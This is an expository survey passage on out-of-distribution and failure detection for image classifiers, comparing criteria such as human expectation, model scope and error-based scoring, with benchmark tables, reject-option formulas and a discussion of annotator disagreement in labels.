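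Even a well-matched score can fail on new classes that people confuse with the training classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, although the original annotators had assigned each photograph to one of them. A Denison barb, for example, was labelled "electric ray". The researchers tested a version of EVA02-L with 21 detectors and reported the best result for each collection, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. FPR95 was 1.2% for iNaturalist plants, 16.9% for NINCO and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD, but 65.0% for the new collection. It was still 64.4% with DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters.

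Labelling mistakes may explain part of this failure. If the training set contains similar errors, the classifier has learned to treat some of these objects as members of ID classes. But Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, and when they supplied the correct names of the new classes, the best model's FPR95 fell to 6.0%. When a language model instead generated the names by listing close relatives of each ID class, FPR95 was about 51%. The image features held enough information to identify most of the new objects, but the detector needed the correct class names to use it.

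## The human-expectation criterion: predictions a person would not accept

MSP gives low scores to images from new classes, but also to images from the training classes that the classifier gets wrong. Under the label criterion, a low score for a misclassified photograph of a dog is a fault, because dogs are among the training classes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) regard the low score as correct. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, they propose that an image should count as in-distribution only if the model's prediction meets human expectations, and that a detector should reject all others.

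If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class the model predicts for an input and $h(x)$ is the class a person would expect, then

$$x \text{ is OOD} \iff \hat{y}(x) \neq h(x)$$

Every fox is therefore OOD for the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, which has no label that a person would accept for it.

### Two complaints about standard tests

Zhu and colleagues' first objection concerns images from training classes that the classifier gets wrong. A standard test counts the whole validation set as in-distribution, so a detector scores lower for rejecting these images. Excluding them from the in-distribution set reverses the ranking of some detectors.

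They also complain that standard tests ignore images of familiar classes whose appearance has changed. Treating all such images alike would not solve the problem. A little added noise rarely affects the prediction, so rejecting every noisy image discards correct predictions. Accepting every corrupted or stylised image, as full-spectrum evaluation does, lets many mistakes through. Judging images by whether the prediction is right avoids having to decide how much blur makes a photograph OOD.

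### The detection error rate

The test that Zhu and colleagues built on this definition has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on its own training images and keep those it labels correctly.
2. Compute the detector's score for each of these images, and set the threshold so that 95% or 99% of them pass.
3. Apply the detector to the test images, and count the wrong predictions it accepts and the correct predictions it rejects.
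4. Divide the total by the number of test images.

The result is the detection error rate (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{accepted wrong predictions} + \text{rejected correct predictions}}{\text{all test images}}$$

DER95 and DER99 are the rates at the two thresholds. DER99 uses the more lenient one, which accepts more images.

Suppose the threshold set from the training images is an MSP of 0.75. Among the ten invented photographs from the first section, the detector accepts three wrong predictions, for the misclassified dog (0.93) and the two foxes (0.95 and 0.80). It also rejects a correct one, for the blurred cat (0.62). Four of the ten decisions are wrong, so the DER is 40%.

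Instead of asking people what they expect for each image, Zhu and colleagues use the dataset's ground-truth labels, since human annotators usually supplied them. These labels are an imperfect record of what people expect. For datasets of new classes, Zhu and colleagues count every prediction as wrong, which is stricter than the definition. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many images in Places, one of these datasets, show an object from a known class, and a person might well accept a prediction that names that object.

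### Whether anything beats MSP

Zhu and colleagues ran nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers, from older convolutional networks to transformers. Four of their eight test sets contain new classes: textures, iNaturalist, and the scene collections Places and SUN. The other four contain known classes: ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and the stylised images of ImageNet-R.

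The table gives DER99 averaged over the eight test sets for eight of the networks. KL-Matching measures how far the classifier's probabilities for an image are from the nearest class average.

| Network | MSP | KL-Matching | ViM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 31.83% | 36.51% | 68.34% | MSP, 31.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.59% | 34.43% | 46.66% | MSP, 31.59% |
| MobileNetV2 | 45.17% | 51.88% | 61.79% | MSP, 45.17% |
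| Inception-v4 | 30.41% | 27.92% | 34.73% | KL-Matching, 27.92% |
| NASNetLarge | 33.83% | 27.00% | 28.28% | Mahalanobis, 25.02% |
| SENet154 | 28.71% | 25.29% | 23.81% | ViM, 23.81% |
| Swin-B | 25.85% | 25.78% | 25.71% | ViM, 25.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.85% | 23.95% | 23.85% | Energy, 22.27% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no single detector consistently beats MSP by a significant margin, and that the field may have overestimated its progress. Averaged over the eight networks, DER99 is 31.5% for MSP, 31.6% for KL-Matching and 39.1% for ViM.

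However, an engineer usually has one network and can choose a detector to suit it. On five of the eight networks, another detector beat MSP by 0.1 to 8.8 points. On NASNetLarge, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score would remove about a quarter of the errors. At the stricter 95% threshold, another detector beat MSP on seven networks, though by less than two points on five of them. MSP is therefore a safe default, but not always close to the best choice.

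The averages also combine performance on known classes with performance on new ones. At the 99% threshold, MSP had the lowest error of all nine detectors on ImageNet's validation set for every network in the table, but it is weaker on new classes. On SENet154, its error averaged 34.6% on the four new-class datasets, against 25.2% for ViM. On the four datasets of known classes, MSP and ViM were almost equal, at 22.8% and 22.4%.

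### How rejecting everything would score

Every image in the four new-class datasets counts as OOD, so a detector that rejected everything would have a DER of zero on them. On the other four datasets, it would be wrong about exactly the images the classifier labels correctly.

Zhu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the average DER for a detector that rejects everything. On VGG19, the Mahalanobis detector accepted over 98% of the images from new classes, so it probably accepted nearly all the others too. Its error rates on the four datasets of known classes (27.9%, 50.7%, 40.5% and 66.4%) should then be close to the classifier's own, which would make the classifier right on about 72%, 49%, 60% and 34% of the images. Rejecting everything would therefore give an average DER of about 27% over all eight datasets, compared with 31.8% for MSP, the best detector tested on VGG19 at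 the 99% threshold. On MobileNetV2, the same calculation gives about 25%, lower than any of the nine detectors achieved at either threshold.

The rule for setting the threshold excludes a detector this extreme, because 95% or 99% of the correctly classified training images have to pass. But averaging still gives stricter detectors an advantage. For MSP on ResNet-50, tightening the threshold from 99% to 95% lowers the average DER from 31.6% to 22.1%, even though it raises the DER on the validation set from 18.8% to 20.4%.

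The same change can do much more harm on corrupted images. On Swin-B, it raises MSP's DER on ImageNet-C from 23.3% to 42.2%. A tighter threshold cannot make the detector accept more wrong predictions, so the whole increase comes from correct predictions that it now rejects. These make up at least 18.9% of the corrupted images.

A test in which half the datasets contain only new classes is therefore a poor guide to how well a system performs when new classes are rare. If 1% of inputs came from new classes and the rest resembled the validation set, rejecting every VGG19 prediction would be wrong about 71% of the time. DER also weights rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one equally, which would not suit a hospital where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check.

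### Model scope

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Joris Guérin and colleagues, reaches nearly the same criterion from work on runtime monitors, components that discard a neural network's unsafe predictions while it is in use. It defines the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : \hat{y}(x) = y(x)\}$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct answer, which may differ from what a person would expect. If a biopsy finds a tumour in a patient whose scan most doctors would call healthy, a model that predicts "tumour" from the scan is within its scope but contradicts human expectations. In image tests the two definitions coincide, because dataset labels stand in for both the correct and expected answers.

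Guérin and colleagues use brightness to show why they prefer this definition to "from a different distribution". They took test images from CIFAR-10, brightened them in steps, and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier:

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.937 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.379 |

No step in brightness is an obvious place for the boundary between ID and OOD. At a brightness factor of 2, accuracy has dropped by 13 points but is still 80%. A detector would discard the correct 80% if it treated all these images as OOD, and pass on the wrong 20% if it treated them all as ID. Individual images do not follow the averages either. The classifier recognised one cat at all four brightness levels but misclassified a frog in its original photograph.

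Guérin and colleagues also consider calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the images at a factor of 2 are ID and those at a factor of 3 are OOD. This rule is unambiguous once the threshold is chosen, and it could reveal that a system in use is getting worse. But a detector has to judge images one at a time, and the rule applies only to sets.

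Their definition also affects how to build a detector. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and engineers would normally include these when fitting a detector to safe inputs. Guérin and colleagues left such images out when fitting Outside-the-Box, a detector that draws a box around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside it. Over 54 dataset-network combinations, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at 68%. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it supports Zhu and colleagues' choice to set their threshold on correctly classified images only.

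### Model-specific OOD detection

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, call their version model-specific OOD detection. They label a test image +1 if the deployed classifier gets it right and −1 if it does not, so images from new classes always get −1. A detector should accept the images labeled +1 and reject those labeled −1.

Their argument for the definition starts from the fact that the same covariate shift affects some classifiers much more than others. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier had misclassified with high confidence. The table gives the accuracy of three networks, including two versions of CLIP.

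| Test images | ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 35.5% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 60.6% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 22.8% | 70.7% |

A detector that rejected all of ImageNet-R would discard correct predictions on 36% of the images with the ordinary ResNet-50 and on 88% with the largest CLIP network. Averly and Chao point out that fixed rules amount to assumptions about the classifier. Rejecting every shifted image and accepting every ordinary one is right only if the classifier fails on all the shifted images and never errs on ordinary ones. Accepting every image of a known class is right only if the classifier gets all of them right.

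Fixed rules can also penalise better classifiers. When Averly and Chao tried to use MSP to reject every ImageNet-R image, it wrongly accepted 71.6% of them with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 92.3% with the CLIP version. The CLIP model does worse on this measure largely because it is more confident on these images, which it also classifies correctly more often.

Averly and Chao report separate results for ordinary images, covariate shift and new classes rather than one average error rate, so a strict detector's gains on one group don't offset its losses on another. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified validation images. Zhu and colleagues set theirs using training images, on which networks tend to be more confident, so it may reject more than the intended share of correct predictions on new images.

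Averly and Chao compared five detectors on several networks. MSP was the best at catching misclassified ordinary images on every network, and generally the best at separating right from wrong predictions under covariate shift. No detector was clearly best for new classes. MSP tended to do worse than others on the most accurate networks but did best with the CLIP ResNet-50. Zhu and colleagues' results show the same difference between misclassified images and new classes, so MSP's good average in their study probably comes from catching ordinary mistakes.

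Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate classifiers, but a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many of the other networks and its mistakes were harder to tell from its correct predictions. Averly and Chao suspect that some modern training techniques make networks overconfident.

### Error detection under another name

The main objection to all three proposals is that this task already has a name. Researchers call it failure detection or failure prediction, and many treat it as separate from OOD detection. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) gives each problem its own definition. For OOD detection, it assumes that OOD inputs come from a different part of the input space and belong to new classes, and it defines a detector's risk as

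$$\pi_{\text{in}}\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{ID}) + (1-\pi_{\text{in}})\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{OOD})$$

where $\pi_{\text{in}}$ is the share of inputs that are ID. This is the overall share of wrong decisions, which is also what DER measures. The two differ only in which inputs count as ID.

OOD detection and error detection may also need different detectors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did relatively poorly at finding a classifier's errors. Li and colleagues, who criticise detectors for measuring confidence instead of novelty, would object to merging the two tasks.

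Under the human-expectation criterion, whether an input is OOD depends on the model as well as the input. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the largest CLIP network changes 71% of ImageNet-A from OOD to ID. Valdenegro-Toro takes the more common view that a model's training set defines what is OOD, so the same inputs are OOD for any two networks trained on the same data. Under the human-expectation criterion, an input can be OOD for one of these networks and ID for the other even if they differ only in their random starting weights, so testers have to mark the images again for each network.

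It is also unclear what the word "distribution" still adds to the definition. Zhu and colleagues describe ID data as the distribution of the training images that the model gets right. Read literally, this excludes sketches that the model labels correctly if all the training images were photographs. The definition in OpenOOD v1.5 had the same problem. Their test instead uses a simpler rule, based only on whether the prediction is right.

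The simpler rule also has odd consequences. If blur has made a cat unrecognisable and the classifier guesses among three labels, it will be right about a third of the time, and the rule counts the image as ID whenever the guess is correct. Perfect detection may also be an unreasonable goal. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "cat" and "dog" and receives only images of those animals. A detector that caught every error would turn it into a perfect classifier, because the user could swap the label on each rejected image. Finding every error is therefore as hard as classifying every image correctly.

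### Whether rejecting errors was always the purpose

Proponents accept most of this description and reply that the purpose of OOD detection was always to reject errors. Papers on OOD detection often begin with the danger of a network making confident mistakes in a car or a hospital. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers adopted OOD detection as a proxy, in the belief that a network correctly classifies the kinds of input its training data contain. A proxy is useful when the real goal is hard to measure, but errors are easy to measure here because the test images have labels and anyone can run the classifier on them.

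*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly demands that if a paper's stated purpose is to catch a particular classifier's wrong predictions, its tests should use that classifier's actual failures and not the detection of distribution shift as a substitute. It also calls for diverse failure sources, so that a detector cannot succeed by handling only one kind.

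This reply is convincing when a system only needs to decide whether to trust a prediction. The fox, the misclassified dog and a cat too blurred to recognise can all lead to the same harm, so a user gains little from a detector that catches only the fox. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise describes testing a system on ID and OOD inputs together as more realistic, and notes that most evaluations still treat them separately.

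But a definition based on mistakes applies only where a model makes predictions that can be wrong, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* acknowledges that anomaly detection often has no underlying task and sometimes no labels. Even with a classifier, some users need to separate unfamiliar inputs from other errors. A biologist searching thousands of photographs for unfamiliar species would want to find a fox if the classifier wasn't trained on foxes, but not a dog that it misclassified. A perfect error detector would return both without distinguishing them.

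## How the results change when the criterion changes

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images. Of these, 700 are ordinary photographs of known classes, and it misclassifies 70 of them. Another 200 are blurred photographs of known classes, and it misclassifies 80. The last 100 show new classes, so it gets all of them wrong. A user who accepted every prediction would get 250 errors, a rate of 25%.

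A detector can be perfect by one criterion and still let many of these errors through:

| A perfect detector of | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Any change in the inputs | 300 | 180 | 120 | 10.0% |
| Errors | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0% |

The error detector is the best of the three for a user who only wants correct answers. The order of the other two depends on the measure. Rejecting every changed image leaves 70 accepted errors, against 150 for the new-class detector, but it also rejects 120 correct predictions, for a total of 190 wrong decisions. The new-class detector's 150 wrong decisions are all accepted errors. If an accepted error has weight 1 and a rejected correct prediction has weight c, the totals are 70 + 120c and 150, so rejecting every changed image has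 the lower total only when c is below two-thirds.

### Perfect OOD detectors on real images

Guérin and colleagues made a similar comparison with real classifiers. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with small changes designed to make a classifier fail (adversarial attacks). With two network architectures, this gave 54 tests.

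A perfect OOD detector can be simulated by using the known ID and OOD labels as its decisions. On the 18 tests with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

Even the 93% is inflated by the large share of OOD images in standard tests. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet misclassified 6.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If a test combines 10,000 of those images with 10,000 from new classes, the network makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect new-class detector catches 94% of them. With only 500 new-class images, the detector catches 500 of 1,130 errors, or 44%. The same network classified 55.2% of images correctly when they were brightened by a factor of 3. In an evenly balanced test, a perfect detector of this change would catch 88% of all errors, but more than half of the images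 it rejected would have been classified correctly.

The choice of criterion also changed the ranking of real detectors. Guérin and colleagues compared six of them in pairs over the 54 tests. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead when the task was to catch OOD images. ReAct clips unusually high feature values before another score, such as MSP or energy, uses them. Its benefit was clearest when the task was to find errors. A team that chose a detector based on OOD results could therefore miss the one that best protects users.

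### How removing misclassified images reversed a ranking

Zhu and colleagues found a larger reversal after a smaller change. They compared MSP with GradNorm, which computes its score from the gradients of the classification loss, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and OOD images from four collections of new classes. When every validation image counted as ID, MSP's FPR95 was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm's. When they kept only the correctly classified validation images, it was 16.55 points better. The detectors, classifier and OOD images stayed the same.

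The 44-point swing arises because the least confident 5% of ID images determine the FPR95 threshold. Suppose the validation set has 100 images and the ten with the lowest MSPs are all misclassified. To accept 95 images, the detector must accept five of those ten, and a threshold that low also admits many images from new classes. Without the misclassified images, the least confident correct predictions set a higher threshold. MSP benefits more than GradNorm because it is better at giving low scores to mistakes.

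The modified version of this test is useful for measuring the detection of new classes alone, because it doesn't penalise a detector for also flagging mistakes on known classes. Neither version measures how well a detector finds those mistakes.

### A common test for failure detection

Paul Jaeger and colleagues recommended the same removal for new-class tests in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Their 2022 benchmark, FD-Shifts, included detectors from OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification (letting a classifier decline to answer) and uncertainty estimation, four fields whose researchers had rarely compared methods. The test images included ordinary and corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes.

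They used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. This matters because some methods change how the classifier trains, and therefore which errors it makes. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may add mistakes that are easy to detect, and so get a higher AUROC.

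The table compares the AURC, as a percentage, of MSP and the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer. BREEDS groups ImageNet objects into broad classes, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Training data | Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Ordinary | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| BREEDS | New varieties of known classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
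| iWildCam | Includes new animal classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Includes CIFAR-10 classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| SVHN | Includes CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.3% | 4.9% |

On every part of the benchmark except new classes, either MSP or a version of it that averages over several randomly thinned copies of the network was best or close to best. OOD detectors led mainly on classes very different from the training data. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the full range of tests.

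Jaeger and colleagues also found that the default 32-bit precision could put MSP at a disadvantage. Many of the highest probabilities were rounded to exactly 1, so MSP could not rank those images against each other. Switching to 64-bit precision raised MSP's AUROC for finding the transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 94.9%. Earlier comparisons that used the default precision may have underrated MSP.

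The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It included only a few of the detectors in use today, and its convolutional networks were small. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the benchmark, also showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If only one of a classifier's 1,000 predictions is wrong, that error adds about 11 times as much to AURC when it is the most confident prediction as when it is in the middle of the confidence ranking.

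Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that are accepted but misclassified, instead of the error rate among accepted inputs. The most confident error counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a method had scored better on AURC even though its classifier was less accurate and it ranked errors worse. This was due to a few confident "errors" on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Two tests can therefore rank detectors differently even if they define an error in the same way.

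### Separate thresholds for novelty and error

All the tests so far give each input a single score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Yang Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes using two. One indicates whether the input is ID under the label criterion, and the other indicates whether the prediction is likely to be correct. The system accepts a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold.

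Their measure DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") balances two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall is the number of accepted correct predictions divided by the number of ID inputs. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. In the example with 1,000 images, 900 show known classes, and the classifier gets 750 of those right. Accepting everything gives a precision of 75%, a recall of 83.3% and an F1 of 78.9%. Rejecting exactly the images of new classes raises F1 to 83.3%, and also rejecting the 150 misclassified images of known classes raises it to 90.9%. F1 can't reach 100% because those 150 images count against recall even when the system rejects them.

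The other measure, DS-AURC, extends AURC to pairs of thresholds and counts every accepted OOD input as an error. Different pairs can accept the same share of ID inputs, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage.

Yang Li and colleagues used MSP as the error score and tried many detectors as the OOD score. The table gives DS-AURC as a percentage, both for MSP in both roles and for MSP paired with the best detector for each test.

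| Training data and OOD classes | MSP for both | MSP and best partner | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 20.2% | 19.6% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 36.8% | 31.3% | 15% |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 24.1% | 22.6% | 6% |
| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 9.8% | 7.7% | 21% |

Adding a specialised OOD score helped much more with far-OOD classes than with near-OOD ones, where the best score raised F1 by less than 0.3 points on either dataset.

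Some of the improvement follows from how the two measures are defined. Both use thresholds chosen with the test labels, and one of the two thresholds can always be set low enough to accept everything, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a fairer experiment, thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied to handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Choosing the pair of thresholds on the digits would have given 31.9%, so using the wrong kind of OOD data to set them lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while adding the second score raised it by only 1.1 points over ReAct alone.

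Joint evaluation can also change which classifier seems better. On CIFAR-100, a training method called CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training and better detection of handwritten digits. But it made the classifier's confidence less reliable for identifying its mistakes, and ordinary training scored better on both joint measures.

### How costs and the share of OOD inputs determine the rule

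The best threshold depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. When all inputs come from known classes, the threshold follows from the theory of classification with a reject option, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for a rejection, the system should reject an input when the probability of its top class is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, that means rejecting every prediction with less than an 80% chance of being right.

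Chow's rule is a reason to prefer MSP to entropy for finding errors, provided the classifier's probabilities are accurate. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes that the best score is then the probability of error, not a measure such as entropy. Suppose the classifier gives one image probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%. The first prediction is more likely to be wrong, but an entropy detector would reject the second image first because its entropy is higher (0.89 against 0.67).

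Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended the rule to include OOD inputs. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and r(x) the expected cost of the classifier's error if x is ID. Rejecting an ID input costs a, and predicting on an OOD input costs b more than rejecting it. Weighing the two possible decisions by the probability that x is ID or OOD gives the best rule, which accepts x when

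$$r(x) + b\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} < a$$

The first term is the risk of an ordinary mistake. The second contains the likelihood ratio from the density criterion, multiplied by a factor for how common and how harmful OOD inputs are. If π is zero, only Chow's rule remains.

Suppose an input has a 10% chance of error and a likelihood ratio of 2, with a = 0.2 and b = 1. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the left side is 0.12 and the system should accept the input. If 10% are OOD, the left side is 0.32 and the system should reject it. The system should also reject it at 1% if predicting on an OOD input is ten times as harmful (b = 10), because the left side is then 0.30. The input and the classifier are the same in all three cases, so a benchmark can't establish the right decision without assuming values for a and b and a share of OOD inputs.

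Franc and colleagues illustrated the conflict between the two terms with an artificial one-dimensional problem. Three known classes have bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3. A rule had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. OSCR, in the table, summarises accuracy on accepted ID inputs across different rates of accepting OOD inputs.

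| Score | AUROC (ID vs OOD) | OSCR | Error rate on accepted ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 88% | 82% | 15.7% |
| Probability of error | 76% | 86% | Could not meet the limits |
| Weighted combination | 88% | 86% | 13.3% |

The classifier makes few mistakes near 3, where the OOD inputs are, so the probability of error is low there. The likelihood ratio rejects inputs in that region but accepts those between −1 and 1, where the other two classes overlap and mistakes are common. Of the three scores, the likelihood ratio is therefore the best at separating ID from OOD inputs but the worst for accuracy on accepted inputs.

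Combining scores helped less on real images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, adding KNN to MSP reduced the error rate on accepted ID images from 0.68% to 0.65%. The theory assumes that no prediction on an OOD input can be correct. This assumption fits images of new classes but not blurred images of cats, which should count as ID inputs with a higher risk of error.

Unlike the two-threshold rule, the formula adds the two risks. With a = 0.2, an input with an error term of 0.15 and an OOD term of 0.10 has a total of 0.25, so the best decision is to reject it. The two-threshold rule, with both limits set to 0.2, would accept it. A combined score is therefore better if a system has only one way to reject an input.

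### Different responses to novelty and error

Many systems can respond to a rejected image in more than one way. In the opening example, a perfect error detector would reject 250 of the 1,000 images as a single group. For 150 of these, the correct label is already on the classifier's list, and the system might find it with a second model or a sharper photograph. The other 100 need a label that the classifier doesn't have. If images like these become more common, the team should add a class, whereas a rise in blurred images may only mean that someone needs to clean the camera.

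The distinction is older than the term "OOD detection". Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, point out that early work on pattern recognition called the two tasks ambiguity rejection and distance rejection. An ambiguous input lies between known classes, while a distant one is far from all of them. Their example is a medical system that may encounter a disease absent from its training data and may also misdiagnose a known disease.

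Cheng and colleagues try to tell the two apart with a single classifier. They train it to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, then calculate

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{1 + \sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator leaves some probability for "none of these". If the logits for cat, dog and truck are −4, −5 and −6, an ordinary softmax gives cat 67%, but this formula gives cat 1.8% and "none of these" 97%. Logits of 4, 4 and −6 instead give cat and dog about 50% each and "none of these" under 1%, which indicates an ambiguous image of a known class.

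Scores do not always behave as theory predicts. Jaeger and colleagues tested one uncertainty measure that should respond to unfamiliar inputs and another that should respond to ambiguity. As expected, the ambiguity measure generally worked better on ordinary test images, but the other measure had no corresponding advantage under distribution shift.

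## Why labels are an imperfect record of what people expect

A tester needs a record of which predictions people accept in order to reject those they would not. Zhu and colleagues use each dataset's ground-truth labels as this record, as do the other error-based tests. A dataset usually stores one class name per image, which doesn't show how many people agreed with it, which other answers they would have accepted, or how much a wrong answer would matter to them.

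### Disagreement between people

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured how much people disagreed about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The researchers collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 per image, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these.

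Suppose 60% of people call a blurry image a cat and 40% call it a dog. Three scoring rules give a prediction different amounts of credit:

| Prediction | Majority label | Any acceptable answer | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the classifier predicts "dog", the image is OOD under the first rule and ID under the second. Under the third it is 40% ID, so a detector that accepts the prediction is charged 0.6 of an error, and one that rejects it is charged 0.4. The second rule also needs a cut-off, because without one a single stray click on "truck" would make "truck" acceptable.

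A majority label can also depend on chance. If five people label this image, the majority will choose "dog" 32% of the time. With 51 people, that falls to about 7%.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report that people gave more than one answer for 64% of the CIFAR-10H images. They fine-tuned eight classifiers and found that all eight agreed on 78% of these images. A single classifier's confidence correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with an absolute correlation of 0.24 to 0.35. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore a poor way to find images that people dispute.

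However, much of the disagreement on CIFAR-10H is slight. If each person clicked the wrong name 1% of the time, about 40% of images would have at least one dissenting vote. The classifiers were unanimous on 5,044 disputed images and wrong on only eight of them. Disagreement was more serious on a set of faces labelled by emotion, where the classifiers were unanimous on 1,195 disputed images and wrong on 103 of them.

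The usual fix is to keep the whole distribution of votes. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AUROC that does this for yes-or-no labels. An image that 60% of experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. On skin images and chest X-rays, using this version often changed which of four networks ranked first, and the rankings varied less when the researchers resampled the annotations.

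The same measure could score an OOD detector, but its maximum is below 100%. Suppose a test has three images, which are 100%, 60% and 0% ID. A detector that ranks them in that order still gets only 89%, because the middle image counts as both 60% ID and 40% OOD and can't rank above itself. Scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different amounts of disagreement.

Vote distributions also matter for setting thresholds, since a rule such as "reject below 80% confidence" assumes that the confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how majority labels can distort it. In an artificial problem with three groups of inputs, annotators split 70/30 on the middle group. After the classifier's confidence was adjusted with a standard method using majority labels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell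 from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against individual annotators' answers.

This fix can be cheap. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen annotation per image worked as well as the full distribution for adjusting confidence. For example, if 60% of people call each of 1,000 images a cat and 40% call it a dog, the majority labels are all "cat", but one random vote per image gives about 600 "cat" labels and 400 "dog" labels. Scoring individual images still takes many votes. To collect them for ten easy classes, Peterson and colleagues paid each person $1.50, or about $3,900 in total.

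A vote distribution does not show why people disagreed. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) lists annotator errors, interface problems, incomplete labelling schemes, ambiguity and difficult items as possible causes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution is itself the ground truth when the uncertainty is genuine. That is reasonable when a facial expression is ambiguous, but not when an annotator clicked the wrong label by accident. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or stable differences between individuals, which could help a team decide whether to merge the votes.

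### Several valid answers

People may also agree about what a photograph shows and still accept several names for it. ImageNet's makers searched the web for images of each class and asked people whether each image contained it. A label of "desk" therefore records that someone found a desk in the picture, but a person asked to name the picture might not say "desk".

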